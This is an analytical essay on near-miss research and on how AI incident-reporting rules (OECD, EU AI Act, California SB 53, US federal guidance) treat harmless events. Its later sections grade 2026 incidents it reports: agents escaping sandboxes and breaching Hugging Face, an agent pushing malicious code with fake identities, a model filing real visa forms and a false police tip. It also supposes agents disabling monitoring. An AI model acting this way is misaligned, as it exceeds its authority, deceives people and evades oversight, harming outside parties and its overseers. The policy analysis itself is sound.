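In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, which they described with Peter Madsen in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover. There was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half of the participants also learned of earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms undamaged. Three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

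Both groups said they accepted the 40% figure, but those who knew about the earlier escapes were more comfortable with it. The escapes could have been a good reason to doubt the figure, because if it were right, a rover would survive three storms in a row only 22% of the time.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin studied the same problem in natural disasters in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). Both members of the public and professional risk experts took fewer precautions after flood or hurricane near misses, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

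The effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. The pattern appeared among people with different levels of expertise and in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

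A near miss can show both that a safeguard held and that little protection was left. At Davis-Besse in 2002, the steel liner held, but it was the only steel left at that spot in the reactor lid. An engineer who reads only that the liner held might conclude that reactor lids are stronger than they look.

A severity grade could have a similar effect. "No harm" describes a disaster that did not occur, while "not effective", the ARMS grade for an airliner saved only by luck, describes one that almost happened. This is only a plausible extension of the research by Tinsley and colleagues, who studied descriptions of hazards rather than official grades. Such experiments also can't show how strong the effect would be among engineers who would have to answer for a failure.

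### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers also care about near misses because they hope that preventing them will prevent accidents. The idea goes back to Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance. In 1931 he estimated that, of every 330 similar accidents involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury.

Wright's 2002 doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, traces later work on this estimate. Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Skiba used West German records to estimate about 70,000 near accidents for every death. These figures are hard to compare because the categories differ, and there is no reason to expect a single ratio, since a steel erector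 who slips is more likely to die than an office worker who slips.

Even an accurate ratio may not help prevent deaths. If a factory has one death for every 600 near misses, halving the near misses will halve the deaths only if the ratio stays the same. It may not, because the factory could halve its near misses by clearing up spilled water and still have just as many people working next to unguarded machinery.

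The 1980 edition of Heinrich's textbook, revised by Petersen and Roos after his death, rejected the popular interpretation. In the American figures it cited, handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of the deaths and permanent total disabilities and almost none of the temporary ones.

Over 40 years, the overall injury rate in the United States fell by 80%, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Heinrich would have expected both rates to fall, but because the second fell by less, the share of injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone rose by about 65%.

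More recent industry data also suggest a loose connection between deaths and less serious injuries. Wright cites Groeneweg's analysis of figures from oil companies, in which deaths had a correlation of 0.66 with injuries that kept people off work and 0.47 with injuries that only restricted their duties. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be none.) The companies defined these injuries differently, and some did not report restricted duties, which may have weakened the correlations.

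### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Wright argues that critics of Heinrich often confuse the claim that minor and major events occur in a fixed ratio with the claim that they have the same causes, known as the common-cause hypothesis. The second claim can be true when the first is false. At a level crossing, for example, a collision may happen because a driver tried to beat the train. The number of deaths then depends on the train's speed and the number of passengers, which don't explain why the driver took the risk.

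Heinrich's evidence for common causes was weak. He assigned a single cause to each of about 50,000 accidents, apparently by himself and without any check on his consistency. In Wright's view, several later studies compared the wrong things. One found that workers were doing similar tasks before major and minor injuries, but a task such as "handling materials" doesn't explain why an accident happened.

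Wright therefore ran a new test with 240 incidents from one British railway company. Seventeen had caused death or injury, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. Wright sorted their causes into 21 types, such as lapses of attention, fatigue and poor equipment design, and compared how often each type occurred at each level of severity.

Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly: poor training, poor procedures and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they have to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. All three made up a larger share of the causes of deaths and injuries than of near misses. Wright concluded that the results gave qualified support to the common-cause hypothesis.

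The qualification matters because, with only 17 injury cases, the test could easily have missed real differences. Wright also set a stricter significance threshold than usual, to avoid false positives from making so many comparisons. That is good practice, but it makes real differences harder to detect. When Wright grouped the causes into four broad categories, none differed significantly, but two would have at the usual 5% level.

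The three differences that Wright found may not be real. Formal inquiries had examined the more serious accidents, while many of the near misses came from confidential staff reports, and analysts could not interview other witnesses about those. A months-long inquiry is more likely to uncover a gap in training than a driver's own report is. Investigators found an average of 4.6 causes for each death or injury and 2.9 for each near miss, which could mean that serious accidents have more causes or just that people looked harder for them.

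Other tests give mixed results. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied trains that had passed a red signal on Dutch railways and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. But when Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal accidents in Finland with 79 other serious ones, they found a significantly different mix of causes. Wright notes that only a few of the 14 causes differed much, and that the 79 serious accidents included events that were only potentially serious.

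### Sorting near misses by potential

The common-cause hypothesis is more convincing for some near misses than for others. Wright describes a study by Kaplan, Battles and Mercer of 371 events in blood transfusion. The researchers graded actual events by the harm that followed and near misses by the harm that could have followed. The causes of the two did not differ significantly when the actual or potential harm was serious or minor, but they did differ between events that had caused no ill effects and near misses that could not have caused any. The researchers used a very strict threshold for significance, so they could have missed differences in the other groups.

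This result fits a proposal by the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who thinks each type of accident has its own pyramid. Near misses involving dropped loads belong in the same pyramid as deaths from dropped loads, and stumbles on the stairs belong with broken ankles. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that nearly all the injuries that kept people off work happened during activities such as walking around the site or using stairs. Eliminating all of these injuries would have done almost nothing to prevent an explosion. Tinline and a co-author likewise found little or no correlation at chemical plants between such injuries and leaks of dangerous substances.

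Most minor injuries do not seem to have had the potential to kill anyone. Around 2011, the consultancies BST and Mercer ORC reviewed injuries at seven large companies and judged that about a fifth of the non-serious ones could have been fatal or life-changing. That share depends on which outcomes the reviewers considered credible, and it will differ in other industries. But it suggests that a total injury count mostly reflects events that were never likely to kill.

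Suppose a building site records 80 trips and 20 dropped loads in one year, then 40 trips and 30 dropped loads the next. The total has fallen by 30%, but dropped loads, which could easily have killed someone, have risen by half. A manager who looks only at the total would probably congratulate the staff. Preventing trips is still worthwhile because trips hurt people, but it does little to prevent deaths from dropped loads.

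Sorting events by potential severity can go wrong if the rater considers only where the event happened. On the railway Wright studied, a train that passed a red signal had no recorded potential for harm if the track layout made a collision impossible. Yet the driver may have missed that signal for the same reason that another driver will miss one at a busy junction. It would be better to ask what the same mistake could do in other places where people might make it.

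### Why counts rise and fall

A count of near misses depends on how many happen and how many of them people notice and report. Cooper describes a randomised trial of 20,802 surgical patients in which staff monitored one group, but not the other, with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Staff detected significantly more episodes of low oxygen in the group with oximeters, but the two groups did not differ in complications after surgery. A hospital that started using oximeters would therefore have recorded more of these episodes even though its patients were no worse off.

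Willingness to report can have an even larger effect. In 2001 Denmark introduced a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents but protected them from punishment and kept their reports confidential. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Flying over Denmark is very unlikely to have become even three times as dangerous in a year.

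People report less when they expect to suffer for it. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway track, pressed its contractors to meet targets for reducing accidents. In 2011 the Rail Safety and Standards Board estimated that 500 to 600 reportable injuries had gone unreported over five years. One warning sign was that too few minor injuries were reported for the number of major ones. A sudden change in a company's own ratio of minor to major injuries can reveal that staff are hiding injuries, even if Heinrich's ratio is a poor guide to preventing deaths.

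Injury counts can also make a dangerous employer look safe. In a 2008 study, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared the official injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical records. Companies where workers thought management took safety seriously had left out 47% of recordable injuries, compared with 81% at companies where workers thought it didn't. If one company of each kind had 100 injuries, the first would report 53 and the second 19, and a client who awarded contracts based on the fewest reported injuries would choose the second.

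A near miss is easier to hide than an injury because nobody needs treatment. This makes a target for fewer near misses particularly unwise, since the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting them. Staff can also meet a target for more reports by filing trivial ones. Regulators can get some idea of why a count is rising by comparing it with something that reporting can't easily change, such as deaths or automatic recordings. If reports double while the recordings show no increase in close encounters, people are probably reporting a larger share of them.

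HSE's point about frank witnesses seems to apply in hospitals too. At the meeting Cooper describes, Runciman, who led Australia's scheme for reporting anaesthetic incidents, argued for using incident reports to understand accidents because people withhold so much after a real one. But confidentiality can keep analysts from interviewing other witnesses, which leaves them with one person's account and no way to tell whether that person has left out a mistake.

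### Talking a grade up or down

Rating near misses by potential severity gives people another way to influence the figures. Some of Wright's near misses came from a confidential scheme that asked railway staff to rate what each incident could have led to. Staff said a third of the incidents could have killed someone. Wright suggests that some may have exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, while others may have imagined every possible failure happening at once. The scheme's administrators then tried rating severity and frequency themselves, but their ratings were unreliable. Hospital reviewers similarly agreed less about potential injuries than about actual ones.

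Managers often have the opposite incentive. If every top-grade event requires an investigation, managers at a hospital with no staff to spare have a reason to decide that death was not a "reasonable" worst case. They can do this without lying about what happened, because the grade depends on a judgement about what could have happened.

Even a classification based on facts is open to this kind of pressure. In 2008, US investigators found that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth air traffic control centre had misclassified 62 events in less than two years, either by blaming pilots for controllers' errors or by recording that no error had occurred.

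An organisation can make it harder to understate a near miss by having someone with no stake in the result assign the grade and record the reasons for it. A regulator can then recheck a sample that includes events with low grades, where understated near misses would be found. Automatic detection also helps, because a manager can't change the distance between two aircraft on a radar recording. But someone still has to decide what that distance means. The FAA's reviewers had the recordings before the 2025 collision near Washington and still missed the danger.

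## AI incident rules: when an event without harm counts

Aviation regulators agree that near-collisions should be recorded, even if they disagree about how to grade them, but people who write AI rules have not settled whether an event that hurt nobody counts as an incident. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Whether a near miss counts usually depends on a few words in the definition, such as "leads to" or "could plausibly lead to".

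The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has separate terms for actual and potential harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An AI hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and this category includes near misses.

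The OECD's definition of harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, breaches of labour and intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. An event can therefore be an incident without injuring anyone. For example, training a model on copyrighted material could be an incident even before anyone uses the model.

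The word "hazard" also covers more than near misses. If an AI agent almost deletes a hospital's records, that is a hazard, but so is a design flaw in software that no hospital has installed. The OECD separately defines "serious" hazards, which could plausibly lead to a death or something comparably bad. This distinction reflects how bad the outcome could have been, but not how close it came to happening. The definition sets no minimum likelihood for an outcome to count as plausible.

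The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, uses one term, "incident", for both harm and near harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Near" is stricter than "plausibly" because it excludes flaws that nobody has triggered, but "alleged" means the definition also covers events that nobody has confirmed.

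This database can include near misses, but the best-known severity ratings of its incidents don't reflect potential harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An incident in which an AI system came within seconds of causing a fatal crash would therefore be rated Negligible in all 13 categories, the same as an incident that could never have hurt anybody.

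A language model assigns the ratings. According to MIT, its ratings match the experts' consensus about as well as two independent experts' ratings match each other. That is a modest standard if AI experts disagree as often as the clinicians who rated harm to patients.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the same operative words as the OECD's definition of an incident. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

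- (a) a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report anything else on the list.

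Only outcome (c) can occur without injury or damage. An AI system that exposes patients' records may infringe data-protection law even if nobody misuses them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this a partial exception to the Act's harm requirement in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They doubt that it works in practice, because a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of an infringement in its own data.

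The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets "indirectly" broadly. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading when choosing a treatment, any resulting injury counts. But if the doctor notices the mistake in time, no harm results and there is no serious incident. The same gap would have let an English hospital ignore the insulin order that a nurse caught.

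The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers of advanced models comply with the Act, goes further. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including breaches that may not injure anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### California's four limbs

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition has four parts. The quotations in this table come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law.

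| Limb | Event | Further condition | Harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal | "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| 2 | "Materialization of a catastrophic risk" | "Harm" | Yes |
| 3 | Loss of control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| 4 | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

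A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

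Under limb 1, a developer whose weights have been stolen doesn't have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt. By then the thief may have published the weights, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copies. Limb 3 has the same weakness, because a model could be out of its developer's control for a month without being reportable, as long as nobody was hurt.

Property damage can satisfy only limb 2, and only if the damage is enormous. If a model carried out a cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody, the attack would probably not qualify.

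Only limb 4 can apply to a harmless event, and it is narrow. The model must have deceived its own developer, so breaking into another company's computers is not enough if the model made no attempt to hide it. Deception doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has "materially increased", a term the law doesn't define.

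Judging that last condition is like estimating how much a weakness at a reactor raised the probability of core damage, but AI developers have no equivalent of the plant models and numerical threshold that nuclear analysts use. Two honest developers could therefore disagree about whether to report the same deception.

SB 53 also gives developers 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The event must already be one of the four types of critical safety incident, so a near miss that is none of these triggers neither deadline, even if it posed an imminent danger.

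### Where summaries of SB 53 go wrong

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. The reporting duty uses the definition in the table. The other definition, in California's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw), helps determine which employees are protected as whistleblowers, and its limb 1 also covers "damage to, or loss of, property".

Gomez and colleagues use the Labor Code definition when they describe what developers must report. That definition covers a theft of model weights that costs a company millions of dollars and injures nobody, but limb 1 does not require the developer to report such a theft.

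They also present 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage as the law's thresholds, and argue that these leave a gap for incidents of moderate severity. This gap exists for cyberattacks and other events that cause no physical injury, but the figures apply only to limbs 2 and 4. A single bodily injury is enough for limbs 1 and 3.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but will give developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. They say an earlier version tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

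The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered certain harmless events, including thefts of model weights and critical failures of a developer's controls, if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York's final law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's, but it covers fewer near misses than the bill did. For example, it covers a theft of weights only if the theft injures somebody.

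SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois too, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. If other states keep copying California's definition, they will also copy its requirement of injury in limbs 1 and 3.

### Running ten incidents through a framework

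Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tried it on ten cases. The procedure has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
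2. Is this kind of incident excluded, as military uses often are?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the removal of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor rates them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
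6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An event that meets criterion 3 goes straight to "escalate", even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They think such a trigger makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may notice that its model weights have been stolen but not see what the thief does with them.

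This works like Britain's list of dangerous occurrences, although some items are harder to recognise than others. A company can usually tell whether its model weights have left its systems, but people may disagree about whether it has lost control of a model.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers' use of an AI coding tool for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
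| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The Moltbook case became an alert because of criterion 8, the near-miss criterion. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3, too low to pass the severity test, but thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the exposure.

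A near miss that isn't on the list in criterion 3 can't be rated above "alert", however bad the accident would have been, much as a harmless nuclear event can't be rated above Level 3. The cap makes more sense for AI incidents than for nuclear events, because the AI rating decides whether several governments have to act, and a near miss may only call for sharing information.

The ricin plot shows how a near miss can be excluded before anyone considers how much harm it could have caused. Police stopped the alleged plot, but it failed criterion 1 because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. A mass poisoning with the same doubts about AI's role would presumably have failed too. The AI Incident Database is less strict and accepts alleged events.

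### What the walkthrough can't establish

The same people designed the framework, chose the cases and decided the answers. They report that the near-miss criterion "correctly identified" the risk at Moltbook, but they checked this only against their own view of the case. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and recommend exercises with a wider range of people.

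One such judgement concerns the agent that attacked the software maintainer. Gomez and colleagues file the case under "loss of control", and a developer's loss of control is on the list in criterion 3. An assessor who applied the list literally might have escalated it. They gave it an alert. (Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it was hard to say who had lost control of what.)

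The severity test raises a similar problem. It requires level 4, and the paper reports that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached that level in any single category of harm. Both passed only after the assessors combined many small events. The assessors seem to have relied partly on their sense that the harm was severe, which is a reasonable judgement but isn't evidence that other people using the framework would reach the same answer.

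Ten cases that had already attracted attention also can't show how many false alarms the framework would produce. A better test would give several teams a few hundred reports, most of them trivial, and hide how each event ended. It would then measure how often the teams agreed and how many harmless events they escalated.

Still, the exercise supports the narrower point that a rule based only on actual harm would have missed Moltbook, a conclusion that doesn't require a validated framework.

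### Proposals to count near misses

Pressure to change these rules grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. California officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

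GovAI's brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, because the EU's rules don't require them even when a company reports. The other recommendations cover tracing agents to whoever runs them, preserving data, protecting companies that report early, and checking that developers fix what went wrong.

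Gomez and colleagues give another reason to make such reports compulsory. In most cases only the developer can see a dangerous event before it causes harm, and the developer has the least incentive to report it.

OpenAI made a more limited request in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

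The word "could" makes this a test of potential consequence, so an event would not have to injure anyone to count. But the conduct has to threaten both security controls and confidential information. A model that deleted another company's files without reading them would not clearly qualify, nor would one that escaped its test environment and then did nothing.

Extending the law to models in training may also change less than expected. SB 53 already requires reports to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so it doesn't exempt everything that happens before release. The harm requirement is the larger obstacle, because a break-in that injured nobody would not meet limb 1 or 3 as written, even if California covered every model in training.

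### The federal steps of October 2026

The US government acted faster than the states. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy such incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

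The task force then put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published guidance, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Unlike the White House's demand, the guidance is voluntary.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as an agent's breach of its operator's rules or safeguards through "significant uninstructed actions" that "may or may not affect an external party". The definition does not mention injury. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

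The OECD defines a near miss as an event that almost caused harm, while the three agencies define it as one in which an agent almost broke through a control. If the agent does break through, the agencies count it as a full incident, even if no harm follows. The nuclear equivalent would be to record a failed diesel generator as an incident because it failed, not because of what might have happened next.

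The hypothetical events below show how much the definitions differ. The entries follow the wording of each text, but a court or regulator might interpret some of that wording differently.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | Hazard | Not covered, though the code of practice covers it | Not covered | Not covered, because a person did it |
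| An agent copies customers' records from another company | Incident, if it violates their rights | Covered, if it infringes fundamental-rights obligations | Not covered, unless it also meets limb 4 | Control incident |
| An agent switches off its developer's monitoring and hides the fact | Hazard | Not covered | Covered, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Control incident |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a firewall stops it | Hazard | Not covered | Not covered, unless it also meets limb 4 | Near miss |

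The federal definition is the only one of the four that treats the last two events as different grades of the same problem. It covers only what agents do without instructions, so it does not cover the theft, and a government that relied on it alone would need a separate rule for stolen weights. It also excludes actions that an attacker tricked an agent into taking, at least when the trick is the primary cause.

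NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set up their own severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list such scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could score the same event differently.

### Objections to reporting near misses

The most practical objection is volume. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and go slightly beyond their instructions in one of every 10,000. That produces 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. If each takes half an hour to review, the company would need nine or ten full-time reviewers, and most of what they read would be trivial.

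Software can sort events first, but it will miss some. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The word "significant" in the federal definition is meant to limit the number of reports. It would be more reliable to have companies log every event, immediately report a short list of event types, and submit periodic totals for the rest. American nuclear analysts screen out most reports, but they receive fewer than 200 a year.

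Vagueness is a harder problem, because a developer can face penalties for failing to report. "Plausibly", "reasonably foreseeable" and "materially increased" all require a judgement about something that didn't happen, and hospital reviewers have often disagreed on such judgements. A cautious company would report everything and add to the volume of reports, while a less cautious one could almost always find a reason not to report. After harm occurs, an earlier near miss also looks more foreseeable than it did at the time.

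Lists of specific events largely avoid the need to estimate what might have followed. "Somebody removed the model's weights without permission" is about as easy to check as "a load-bearing part of the crane failed". But a list will miss kinds of event that nobody has thought of, which is a serious drawback in a field this new. That is a reason to update the list often and to keep a voluntary channel for reporting everything else.

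Companies also worry about legal exposure. Hoefer notes that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Those details help other developers prevent a repeat, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early, frank reports. Denmark's air traffic controllers reported far more once the law protected them from punishment, though they were individuals describing their own mistakes. A company with billions of dollars at stake might be harder to reassure, and the public might object to protecting it after a serious event.

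SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and lets officials withhold anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. This confidentiality makes reporting safer, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help somebody else's agent do the same. But other developers may never see the details of a failure that their own models share.

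Instead, they will get an anonymised, aggregated summary, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce every year from January 2027. If the summary covers only events that met the current definition, it may contain very little.

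## Three AI incidents of 2026, graded in different ways

California's first summary will probably leave out three of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, because nobody has reported an injury from any of them. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. In another, a model from the developer Anthropic tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In the third, an Anthropic model filed visa applications with the US government. Their potential consequences differ widely, which makes them a useful test of the methods from aviation and nuclear power.

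### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Its agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared, reached the internet, exchanged messages without permission and looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems.

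One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

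Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and staff connected the two events the next day. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. They may have done no more harm mainly because they wanted test answers and had no reason to cause damage.

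OpenAI notified the EU authorities, as GovAI notes, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill instead, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California's attorney general nevertheless opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball).

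### The malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In late July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of those 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall.

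In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment.

AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It concluded that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

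### The visa applications

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Hoefer reports that officials processed none of them and that the department said its systems were never compromised.

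Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this group of cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than the company's earlier cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

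The same disclosure included a more worrying mistake by another model. Hoefer recounts that the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July, and that Anthropic did not detect it until late September.

### Grading the three

ERC, the aviation method, defines accidents by deaths and damaged aircraft, so its classes have to be adapted to AI incidents. In the table, "catastrophic" means serious damage at many organisations, "major" means serious damage at one organisation or serious harm to one or two people, and "minor" means inconvenience or a small cost. For the INES logic, the initiator is an agent acting outside its limits, and the defences are whatever keeps those actions from hurting outsiders. The initiator actually occurred in all three events. The grades are illustrations, not official ratings.

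| | Hugging Face breach | Malicious code | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consequence | Stolen data and credentials | No harm found | 20 forms that nobody processed |
| Most credible accident | Major: the break-in that happened | Major: the code damages an organisation that installs it | Minor: an official acts on a false application |
| Barriers left | Not effective | Minimal | Effective |
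| ERC score | 500 | 101 | 2 |
| Level by INES logic | 3 or higher | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption that moves the grade most | The damage would have stayed within Hugging Face | Few people use the software | Only this form matters |
| Grade if that assumption is wrong | Up to 2,500 | 502, or Level 3 | 21 for a false police tip |

The malicious code ranks no higher than the visa forms by actual consequences, but its ERC score is about 50 times higher because it could have done more damage and there was little to stop it.

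The Hugging Face breach goes in ERC's "not effective" column because an accident happened. Its score rises to 2,500 if the agents could also have tampered with material that Hugging Face's users download, and nothing prevented it except that they were not trying to. Under the INES logic, the breach rates at least Level 3 because the agents actually challenged the defences and the defences failed. Actual consequences could raise that rating, but INES measures them in radiation and damage to nuclear facilities, so someone would have to write an equivalent for stolen data.

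If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, that one further failure could have caused the accident. This points to Level 3 on INES, but the scale has a lower cap where the worst possible accident is small. The number of people who use the software therefore affects both grades. The refusal counts as a barrier here because reviewing contributions is part of a maintainer's job. A rater who thought most maintainers would have approved the code would attribute the refusal to luck and grade the incident 500.

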